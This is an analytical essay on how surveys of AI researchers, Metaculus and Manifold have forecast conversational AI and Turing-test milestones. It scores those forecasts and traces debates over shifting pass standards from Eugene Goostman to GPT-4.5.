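| Translate | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
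| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 in one table, not yet in another |
| Read a text aloud | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

All eight predicted dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, even though language models improved greatly in that time. The worst prediction was for answering questions with no settled answer, such as what causes birth rates to fall as countries develop. Researchers in 2016 thought this was ten years away, and so did researchers in the 2022 survey, which closed about four months before ChatGPT came out.

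Respondents also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. In 2022, respondents' median date for AI playing well enough to win the World Series was 2027. Alexander says AI could write simple Python programs and group unfamiliar images in 2021, but the 2022 respondents expected both in 2025.

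Respondents may have found it strange to see a finished task on the list and assumed they had misunderstood it, although a few did answer zero. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five tasks that no system had done when the researchers answered and that ChatGPT was the first to achieve. The median predictions were still four, five, five, nine and ten years. The right answer was zero by the survey's definition, since OpenAI could clearly have built a system to do these tasks within a year.

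Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view of each task. They may instead have picked a number of years that sounded right for something hard but possible, and would sound just as right whenever they were asked. Six of the eight language medians in 2022 were exactly five or ten years away, which fits this suspicion. The two surveys were six years apart, so every date would have moved six years later if respondents always gave the same number of years, and none would have moved if they had fixed dates in mind. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later.

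This also casts doubt on the good result from 2016. Half of the language medians that year were exactly ten years, which was not far from the truth but may not have reflected careful thought. A group that habitually predicts "five to ten years" will seem accurate if surveyed five to ten years before a breakthrough, but not if surveyed four months before. One round cannot distinguish skill from lucky timing, but the two together suggest that luck played a large part.

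### After ChatGPT

The next round came in October 2023, when researchers had used ChatGPT for most of a year and GPT-4 for seven months. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) widened the survey to six publication venues, offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies. They asked about all 32 tasks again, including any they thought AI had already achieved. Between the two rounds, 21 forecast dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year earlier.

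Forecasts for language tasks shortened more than most. With extreme answers trimmed, the average predicted wait for a 50% chance that AI could do the task fell by 5.0 years for questions with no settled answer, 2.7 for transcription, 2.7 for translation, 2.3 for open-ended questions, 1.9 for reading aloud, 1.6 for factual questions, and 1.2 each for telephone banking and essays. Only the drops for questions with no settled answer, transcription and open-ended questions were clearly larger than chance would explain. The small drop for essays is the most surprising, because many students were already using ChatGPT to write them.

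ChatGPT reduced the error in these forecasts but did not eliminate it. In 2022, the median respondent expected AI to be able to answer factual questions in about four and a half years and questions with no settled answer in ten. Those estimates then fell by 1.6 and 5.0 years, which still left the tasks about three and five years away, a year after the release of a chatbot that Levermore and Alexander thought could do both.

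It had a much larger effect on views of the distant future. The combined forecast for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A researcher with a detailed model of AI progress would presumably have shortened the expected wait for near-term language tasks by at least as large a proportion. The mismatch suggests that many answers expressed a general feeling about how fast the field was moving.

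On another 2023 question, closer to conversation, 81.4% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would be able to "talk like a human expert on most topics". Nearly a fifth thought the chance was about even or lower. There is no agreed test for this ability, so the forecast can't be scored strictly. GPT-4 could already talk fluently about most subjects in 2023, though not always correctly, and the doubters look too cautious in light of its successors.

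The mix of respondents may have affected these results. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not reply in 2023, and found that those who worked in industry were only 61% as likely to take part as invitees overall. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Companies built the largest language models, and some of their staff knew what those models could do months before the public did. A survey with more of these employees might have given earlier dates for the language tasks. Grace and colleagues found no sign that participation had a large effect on the answers they checked, but they could not check what industry researchers knew about unreleased models.

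No later round of the 32 tasks was found. The closest successor is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys the same people repeatedly, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, can help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. In the earlier surveys, a predicted date could change simply because different people had replied.

The panel's questions also show how far the field's attention has moved from language. One is when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave a median of 2030 in a survey that began in April 2026. The median was 2037 for the public and 2028 for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

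AI experts have continued to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Experts underestimated it less than superforecasters or the public did. Among the groups he scored, it was mainly the leaders of AI companies who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

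## Have forecasting platforms and prediction markets done better?

Forecasting platforms have beaten simple guessing on AI questions overall, but they have almost no track record on conversational AI. Only one settled market on a conversational milestone has a usable score, and its traders were badly wrong. The main questions about Turing tests were still open at last report. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet with Kapor, while prices on the play-money market Manifold ranged from 52% to 60% that year.

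### How many opinions become one number

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, which can be probabilities or ranges of dates or values. Its Community Prediction is a median weighted by the age of each forecast. A second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result away from 50%, a step called extremising. The usual argument for extremising is that people hold different evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to think an event 70% likely, their reasons together justify a figure above 70%.

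Manifold users instead buy and sell shares at prices set by a formula. A YES share pays one unit of play money if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks the chance is 70% should pay up to 0.70 for it.

In a simple version, the market starts with 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and their product must stay at 10,000. The probability is the number of NO shares divided by the total, which is 50%. Suppose a trader spends 50 units on YES. The market converts the money into 50 shares of each kind, then gives the trader about 83 YES shares to bring the product back to 10,000. That leaves about 67 YES and 150 NO, so the probability rises to 150/217, or 69%. Anyone who thinks that is too high can try to profit by buying NO. In a market with few traders, though, one person's trade can move the price a long way, and the price can stay there.

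### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 about a number or date. About 2,000 people had forecast the yes-or-no questions and about 1,100 the others. The review used Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions and the continuous ranked probability score for the others, averaging each over the time the question was open. On both measures, a lower score means a better forecast.

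| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 questions about numbers or dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline forecast was 50% for every yes-or-no question, and for the others it treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. The Community Prediction's score was 17% lower than the baseline's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on the others. The baseline for the others is easy to beat, because question writers often set wide ranges and almost anyone can rule out parts of them. The 50% baseline isn't very demanding either. If 29% of the events happened, someone who knew only that figure and gave it as the forecast for every question would score about 0.206.

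An earlier analysis had found a Brier score of 0.237 and called the forecasts "near chance". Metaculus objected that this figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. It also tested whether the crowd's probabilities matched the outcomes, and found too little evidence to reject perfect calibration. With 64 questions, that test would miss a good deal of miscalibration. A reader noted that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data. A reviewer pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code.

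Using every question is the better way to judge the platform, since it leaves less room to pick a flattering or damaging sample, but not necessarily the better way to judge forecasts about conversation. The 152 questions covered subjects including company strategy, export bans, research funding and computer hardware. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one, and called the choice of comparison group an open problem. The three questions described below had not resolved, so they aren't included in these scores.

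Extremising improved the yes-or-no forecasts but made the others slightly worse. According to one reviewer, the crowd was already overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and extremising increased that overconfidence. These mixed results are a reason to be careful about extremising forecast dates for Turing tests.

### Two questions about a two-hour test

Barnett opened the Metaculus question on the Kapor–Kurzweil bet in May 2020, and 525 people had answered it by October 2025. Two years later he added a more general one, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Each adjective has a definition:

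- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges, and all the people competing against the AI, have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails.
- "Adversarial" means that the judges sincerely try to expose the AI and the human competitors sincerely try to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five competitors, it has to beat only one of them in the eyes of half the judges. Suppose that the AI is a perfect imitator, so three judges can only guess which of the six candidates is the machine. Each has a 5/6 chance of guessing wrong, and the chance that at least two do so is

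3 × (5/6)² × (1/6) + (5/6)³ ≈ 93%

The same imitator would have only a 56% chance of meeting the ranking condition in one trial of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. Barnett's later question therefore has the easier pass mark, and is difficult because it requires experts on both sides. The bet's committee may also choose experts, but doesn't have to.

In October 2025, the median forecast date for the long test was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. A straight line between the median and the later date gives a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Forecasters on the same platform put the chance of a pass in the bet at 85% by the same deadline. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. The bet also has an organiser and a final session, whereas nobody has promised to hold the long test.

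Both forecasts had become slightly less favourable to the machines. When Manifold opened a market that cited them, the Metaculus forecasts were about 88% for the bet and July 2028 for the long test. The long-test forecast later moved to March 2029, and then to May 2029. Around the same time, language models began to win short three-party tests. The forecasters may have thought five-minute tests were irrelevant, or begun to doubt that anyone would organise a two-hour one.

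The October 2025 forecast also gave a 25% chance of a pass by 9 November 2026, so the lack of a pass by then would hardly count against it.

### The "weakly general AI" question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the Metaculus question with the longest history, includes conversation as one of four conditions that a single system must meet. The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was for a text-only program that judges could not tell from a person. It must also score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences like Winograd's example about the councilmen, outscore three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

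*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversational condition is the hardest because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. If so, the forecast is mostly about conversation. But it also depends on somebody testing one system on all four tasks, so its date isn't a prediction for conversation alone.

The median date has moved a great deal:

| Forecast made | Median date | Approximate years ahead |
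|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 15 |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | 20 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | 10.5 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | 6.7 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 |

The figures for 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the one for February 2021 comes from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The other three from 2022 come from a blogger's log, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). The log doesn't name the Metaculus question, but its dates fit this one. The July 2025 figure and the latest one found, from June 2026, come from Metaculus itself.

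The Metaculus crowd's date moved three years earlier between 21 April and 19 June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Nine days after the release, the date was 17 months earlier than it had been in July, but the blogger thought that ChatGPT had not moved it by much. In the same months as the spring change, surveyed AI researchers were giving later dates for language tasks than their predecessors had in 2016. The two groups answered different questions, but this contrast is the best sign in the record that forecasters on a platform noticed the progress in language models sooner than the researchers did.

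The crowd then seems to have become too optimistic about how soon weak AGI would arrive. In March 2023, Leong's *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* reported a median a little over two years away. The question was still open in June 2026, so both that median and the January 2026 date were at least several months too early. A forecaster should expect half of all medians to be too early, but this one also kept moving later. It was about two years away in July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026.

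A forecast that stays two years away resembles the speech researchers' habit of answering "in ten years". A more charitable explanation is that forecasters believed AI was already capable enough and moved the date because nobody was running the tests. The Loebner contests ended after 2019, and no laboratory has much to gain from teaching a language model an old Atari game under these rules. We can't tell from the median which explanation is correct.

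Small changes in the predicted date mean little, because it can shift by months without a comparable change in AI. On 19 April 2022 it moved five months earlier in under three hours, and by the next morning it had moved another four.

### Why Manifold gave Kurzweil lower odds

Several Manifold markets cover the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. Manifold's *AGI When?* lists the largest at 58% in April 2025, and Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists it at 52% late that year. A smaller duplicate, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July. The latest price found for the largest market is 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, a third-party listing.

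For Kurzweil to win in the ordinary way, the organisers must hold a valid test, someone must enter a system built to pass it, and the system must pass. His chance is the product of the three:

P(win) = P(valid test) × P(suitable entrant, given a test) × P(pass, given both)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Clara and David, agree about the technology, and both think that a system built for the test would have a 90% chance of passing. Clara is nearly sure that the event will go ahead, with a 98% chance of a valid test and a 96% chance of a suitable entrant. David puts those chances at 90% and 68%.

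Clara: 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90 ≈ 85%

David: 0.90 × 0.68 × 0.90 ≈ 55%

Their answers differ as much as those of Metaculus and Manifold did, although they agree about what AI can do. Kurzweil could also win if Kapor conceded. David sees a 39% chance that no suitable system takes a valid test, and if Kapor would concede in a quarter of those cases, Kurzweil's total chance of winning rises to about 65%.

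Some traders reasoned much as David does. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one doubted that any tests were planned and thought such a market would most likely pay out through a concession. Another expected the foundation behind the bet to hold its test, but thought nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough, so Kurzweil would lose "by the letter". The claim that nobody would train such an AI is too strong. GPT-4.5 and Llama needed only a persona prompt to pass the short test, and anyone can download Llama and train it further. Lying consistently for two hours may take more work, but Kurzweil and his supporters have a reason to pay for it.

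The prices fit this explanation poorly. *AGI When?* pays out according to the year in which a system *capable* of passing a high-quality Turing test exists, so in principle its prices don't depend on whether anyone holds the official test. Some time after April 2025, one trader added up its probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%. The markets on the bet were only two to four percentage points lower. If both kinds of price were accurate and the two tests were equally hard, traders must have been almost certain that a suitable entrant would take a valid test.

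However, the tests may not be equally hard. A trader described the "high quality" version as having AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as the human competitors. If traders expected the bet's committee to choose an easier panel, a higher chance of passing could offset their doubts about whether the test would go ahead.

(The market's headline date at the time was 2031, even though it gave more than even odds of success by 2029, because the headline was an average of the possible years instead of a median.)

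A long wait for payment can also keep a market's price from matching what traders believe. A trader who was 85% sure Kurzweil would win in July 2025 could buy YES at 0.60 and expect 0.85 about four and a half years later, a return of 8% a year. Someone who can find mispriced markets that close next month has better uses for the money. The delay explains why a price that is too low might stay low, but not why it was too low in the first place.

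A second market also suggests that these prices were rough. In late 2025, when the main market stood at 52%, the second gave a 56% chance that the main market's price would rise above 80% by the end of 2026. For both to be right, the main market's price would have to fall to about 16% on average in the remaining cases, because 0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 16 ≈ 52. With no test scheduled, it is hard to think of news that would make traders so pessimistic about Kurzweil's chances within a year.

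Metaculus's 85% forecast looks somewhat high. For the forecast to be right, each of the three parts must be at least 85% likely, unless a concession makes up the difference. But even a perfect imitator would have only a 59% chance of winning two of three trials, if the committee required that many. Forecasters at 85% must therefore expect a lenient committee, several sessions, or a machine that seems more human than the people do, all of which are possible.

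### The few settled cases

The only market with a clear result was Manifold's *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*. In late 2024 the Forbes columnist Rob Toews had predicted that an AI system would pass such a test in 2025, and traders bet on whether he would count his prediction as correct. Late in 2025 the price was 76%. The market resolved NO on 15 December, which gives that price a Brier score of 0.58.

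Only 18 people traded in this market, and its outcome depended on one writer's opinion. But Toews was grading his own prediction and had no motive to mark it wrong. The result also agrees with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which listeners usually recognised the voice systems as machines. The traders may have expected Toews to grade generously, so part of their mistake could have been about him rather than about voice technology.

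Another question could not be scored because of the contest it depended on. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) drew only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and it resolved as "ambiguous". Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was far more popular, closing with 791 forecasters and a median of 60%, but it was still unresolved in December 2024. I found no later result.

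Older markets don't fill the gap, because we found no price history for a claim about conversing machines. According to *Idea Futures*, the Foresight Exchange, which Sean Morgan started in the 1990s, was the first general betting game on the web, and more than 1,500 people bet play money there on over 200 questions. A 2001 report in *Science*, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science*, found that its prices "strongly correlate with observed outcome frequencies". That is encouraging about play money, but prices can correlate with outcomes and still all be too high.

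A forecasting tournament produced more results, though none about dialogue. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants expected on three tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

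QuALITY comes closest to conversation, since it tests whether a machine has understood what it read. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. Despite their strong general record, the superforecasters underestimated language models, as did the AI researchers surveyed that summer. The three results are correlated, like most outcomes that depend on language models.

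One scored market cannot show whether a platform is calibrated on questions about conversational AI. We would need roughly 90 independent questions rated at 70% to tell whether those events happen 70% of the time rather than 60%. With that many questions, the gap would be twice the typical sampling error. Manifold describes its forecasts as within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but that figure covers all subjects, and most of its markets resolve before 2029.

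About a dozen questions would be enough to tell an 85% forecaster from a 55% forecaster. Metaculus and Manifold disagreed by about that much on Kurzweil's bet, but it is a single question, and its result will have a large effect on their scores regardless of which has the better method. If Kurzweil wins, Metaculus's 85% will score 0.02 and Manifold's 52% will score 0.23. If he loses, the scores will be 0.72 and 0.27.

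## Why did the definition of success keep changing?

Turing left most of the rules of his game open, so contest organisers wrote their own, and programs met those rules with tricks. Testers then made the rules stricter. Meanwhile, many researchers decided to test intelligence instead of imitation, and companies began training chatbots to be helpful rather than to pass for people. Sceptics therefore often had good reasons to reject an announced success. Some people think the sceptics just raised the standard whenever a machine met it. The best way to check that charge is to read what the sceptics wrote before the success was announced.

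### How a forecast became a pass mark

Turing forecast that by 2000 interrogators would make the correct identification no more than 70% of the time. He did not say how many interrogators to use, or that fooling 30% of them would count as passing.

A change of name may have encouraged people to look for a pass mark. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Blay Whitby argues that commentators who relabelled the "imitation game" the "Turing test" made it sound more like a formal test than Turing intended. Whitby adds that Turing was always careful to call it a game, but Turing's 1950 paper also calls it a test, as William Rapaport points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026).

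By June 2014, people were treating Turing's forecast as the pass mark for his test. The contest's organisers announced Eugene Goostman's win in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), which said that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute typed conversations. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges, then referred to "Turing's 30% criterion" in Communications of the ACM. Shin's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) still reported that Goostman had passed.

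Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, objected within days to the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports his explanation that Turing expected 30% by 2000, but that the standard for passing was the error rate in the man-woman game. He also thought Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before crediting a machine with human-level intelligence. If 30% were enough, he said, the simulated patient Parry had already passed in 1972 by fooling 48% of psychiatrists.

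The rule was also easy to satisfy by luck. Each program took part in 30 tests, so it needed to fool ten judges, since nine would have been exactly 30%. Five programs competed. Suppose that each had a 25% chance of fooling any one judge, which was Elbot's rate in 2008. A single program would then fool ten or more judges about 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five would do so is

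1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

The contest would have announced a pass two times in three even though no program was really good enough. (This treats the programs' results as independent, and the other four may have been worse than Elbot.)

The 30% pass mark was also an odd choice for this format. Mols describes talking with a person and a chatbot side by side and having to say which was which, so random guessing would give the machine 50%. Goostman's 33% passed under the organisers' rule but was well below the standard that Jones and Bergen applied to GPT-4.5.

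### Tricks, and rules to stop them

Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, was open about using the character's age to excuse its ignorance. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Goostman in 2014 whether it read *The New Yorker*, it replied that it read so many books it could not remember which. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus cites an analysis of the program's methods, which included changing the subject, asking questions and occasionally joking.

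Earlier programs had done much the same. One winner of the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) found puns, quotations and emotional outbursts in the contest's transcripts, but few straight answers to questions.

None of this broke the rules, since Turing had said on the radio that the machine could use tricks. But evasive replies are easy to write and show little about what else a program can do, so testers looked for rules that would make evasion fail. The Loebner organisers dropped fixed topics, Kapor and Kurzweil chose two-hour interviews, and Jones and Bergen added ELIZA to check for careless interrogators. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compared a simple test with an enhanced one, in which people used two chat windows at once, and found that AI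 deceived people much more easily in the simple one.

These changes improved the tests, but they also mean that forecasts of "passing the Turing test" made in 1990 and today may refer to tests of very different difficulty.

### Wanting intelligence instead of imitation

Other critics thought that no set of rules could save the game. In 1995, when no program was close to passing, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that passing was "not a sensible goal" for their field. (They gave Turing's figures as ten minutes and a 70% success rate for the machine, more than double the rate in his forecast.)

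Hayes and Ford's main objection was about experimental design. The machine succeeds when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but failing to find a difference may only mean that the judge asked poor questions. Someone can always try a cleverer judge or a longer conversation, so the test has no natural end. Judges' standards also change. ELIZA had once impressed people, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges instantly spotted programs that sounded a little like it. Hayes and Ford expected this to continue, and suggested that people might soon regard even simultaneous translation as "merely mechanical".

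They also thought the game rewarded the wrong skill. To win, a machine must hide anything it does better than people, lie about itself and perhaps make its human rival look mechanical. They said such a machine would be "an artificial con artist". They compared the goal with early attempts to build aircraft by copying birds, and noted that flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on problems such as lift and control.

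One of their criticisms was that the game could not measure partial progress, but win rates like those in Jones and Bergen's study measure it fairly well. Their point about cleverer judges still holds, since nobody seems to have run a controlled three-party test of a current model with AI experts as judges.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known test of language that doesn't involve deception. He named it after Terry Winograd and modeled it on Winograd's sentence about councilmen and a permit. In a simpler example from Levesque and colleagues, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", and the program must identify what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

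The pairing is meant to prevent programs from scoring well by using shortcuts. A program that always chooses the first noun, or the noun that most often appears near words about size, will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so such a program should score about 50%.

The designers also had to avoid sentences that could be answered without understanding them. In one bad example, some women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. It's enough to know that pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. People associate racing cars with speed, so the designers replaced the car with a delivery truck.

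A test would have about 50 questions, take a person 25 minutes and need no expert judge. A program would pass if it came near human accuracy, which is presumably close to 100%. It would be very unlikely to pass by luck, because the chance of guessing 45 or more answers correctly is about two in a billion.

Levesque and colleagues also predicted that access to a large body of text would probably not help much with the challenge, which they called "far beyond the current state of the art". They believed the most likely route to success was to write down common-sense knowledge in a formal language and program a computer to reason with it, but they said "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

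At first the challenge looked as hard as they had said. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, set out plans for a contest, which took place in 2016. The best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, according to New York University's page on the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round.

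Three years later, several systems scored above 90%. They were language models trained on large amounts of text and then trained further on problems of this kind. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews what happened. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's three original authors, helped write the review, as did Marcus. None of them had much reason to exaggerate a success for language models, which makes their use of the word "defeat" more credible, even though 90% is slightly below the original pass mark.

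The prediction about method was wrong. Text helped enormously, and the winning systems did not depend on knowledge that people had written in a formal language. The claim about difficulty had no date, but by 2019 programs had largely solved a task that was "far beyond" the best of them in 2012. The narrower claim that no *obvious* statistical test would give the answers is defensible, because language models learn much more than which words occur together.

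In 2012 they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. This condition, which they stated in advance, left them room to reject a system that passed. But people now dispute whether language models have world knowledge or reason, so the condition can't settle the matter.

### Assistants that say they are machines

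Hayes and Ford wrote that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless", because computers are valuable for doing what people can't. Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. Few customers would pay for an assistant that pretends not to know things or makes typing errors to seem human. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that a main goal of AI development today is to do economically useful work, "not fool judges".

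This training affects test results, since some models identified themselves as AI, and GPT-4.5 did far better with a persona. An ordinary chatbot's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine could pass. A forecast that someone *can* make a machine pass may come true years before a forecast that people will mistake their everyday chatbots for humans, which may never come true.

Companies also now have a financial interest in a different definition. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work, with no mention of conversation. Under an agreement from October 2025, Microsoft has special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has achieved artificial general intelligence, and an expert panel must verify any such announcement. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports these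 terms and raises the question of how the panel will decide.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

The same article argues that people did change the definition. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition. Researchers call this the AI effect. According to the article, GPT-4.5's success in 2025 "barely made the news".

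The charge is easier to judge with dates. A standard can be a response to a result only if someone proposed it afterwards.

| Standard | Proposed | Latest prominent success by then | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes (Turing's forecast) | 1950 | None | Met in 2014 on a loose reading, or 2025 in a controlled test |
| Two-hour interviews by three judges (Kapor and Kurzweil) | 2002 | None in open conversation | Open |
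| Near-human accuracy on Winograd schemas | 2012 | None in open conversation | Above 90% by 2019 |
| Answering questions about a television programme (Marcus) | 2014 | Goostman | Nobody had fully built the test by April 2025 |
| Turning $100,000 into $1 million (Mustafa Suleyman) | 2023 | ChatGPT | No known pass |
| Multi-day work tasks (Ng) | 2026 | GPT-4.5 | No known pass |

Critics can say in their defense that they objected early. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) argued that the first Loebner contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result. Marvin Minsky called the prize "stupid" in 1995 and urged Loebner to revoke it. No machine was close to winning at the time, so these objections were not attempts to deny a machine its victory.

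The rules of the 2002 bet also held up when first tested. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014) records that when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter in 2014 whether Goostman had settled the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all". Kurzweil agreed, against his own interest. Goostman also gave researchers a good reason to look for new tests. Marcus wrote in 2014 that its success did little to show whether its methods had lasting value, and a decade later he concluded that it had contributed nothing lasting to AI. Changing a standard is ordinary good practice when a program can meet it without the ability it was supposed to measure.

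People who accuse critics of changing the standard can cite an example that predates the Turing test. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Gonçalves writes that Turing was willing to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949. His critics, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it follows rules, and demanded mastery of language. Turing responded with a game based on language. Now that machines have learned to use language, many people say it was never what mattered. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed beforehand that learning and using language required no intelligence.

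Some influential people had accepted conversation as the standard. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that can "reliably pass the Turing Test". Levesque and colleagues wrote that using what we know is the only explanation for our ability to answer Winograd's example. The complaints about Goostman are also hard to apply to GPT-4.5, which composes its replies instead of drawing on a stock of prepared ones.

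Both sides are partly right, because one is describing individual critics and the other the field as a whole. Most of the named critics have been consistent. Marcus dismissed Goostman and GPT-4.5 for largely the same reasons, and critics who never accepted a standard can hardly be accused of changing it. But the field as a whole does seem to have retreated from a standard that one of its textbooks once used to define it. Some people have also lowered the standard, most clearly in 2014, when the organisers treated a 30% error rate as a pass.

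The changing definition of success mainly affects how we score forecasts of "human-level" AI or of machines that "pass the Turing test" that didn't specify how to check. It matters less for forecasts with stated criteria, because nobody can now change what Turing wrote about 70%, and Kapor would need Kurzweil's agreement to change the terms of their bet.

### What people would use instead

After Goostman, researchers began to discuss replacements for the Turing test in earnest. The Winograd challenge was one of several discussed at a 2015 workshop called Beyond the Turing Test, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning. Marcus, who helped organise a conference on the subject, told Nautilus that everyone in the room thought the Turing test "illegitimate". *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) lists other proposals, including the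 Lovelace Test, which assesses whether a machine can produce original ideas that go beyond its training data.

People soon made forecasts about new tests too. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million by inventing a product, finding a manufacturer and selling the product online. Shin reports that Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. No AI is known to have passed by June 2025, so the forecast was apparently too early.

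Marcus still thinks the Turing test measures "human gullibility". In April 2025 he wrote that GPT-4.5's success did not show that it could fool a trained judge for hours, which is true. He also wrote that ELIZA had beaten ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. That was true only of GPT-4o, and the gap was too small to mean much. GPT-4.5 without a persona won more often than ELIZA. Marcus would prefer to ask machines about the plot, humour and sarcasm of a programme they have just watched. He estimated that a proper version of this test might cost $25 million to $50 million, and offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

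Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test to pass. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who chat casually and accept what they see, from "incredulous" ones, who know what to expect of intelligence and look for what is missing. In January 2026 he concluded that language models had passed with credulous judges but not with incredulous ones. This distinction explains how informed people can disagree about whether machines have passed, but it is less useful for scoring a forecast, because an incredulous judge can always require more of the machine.

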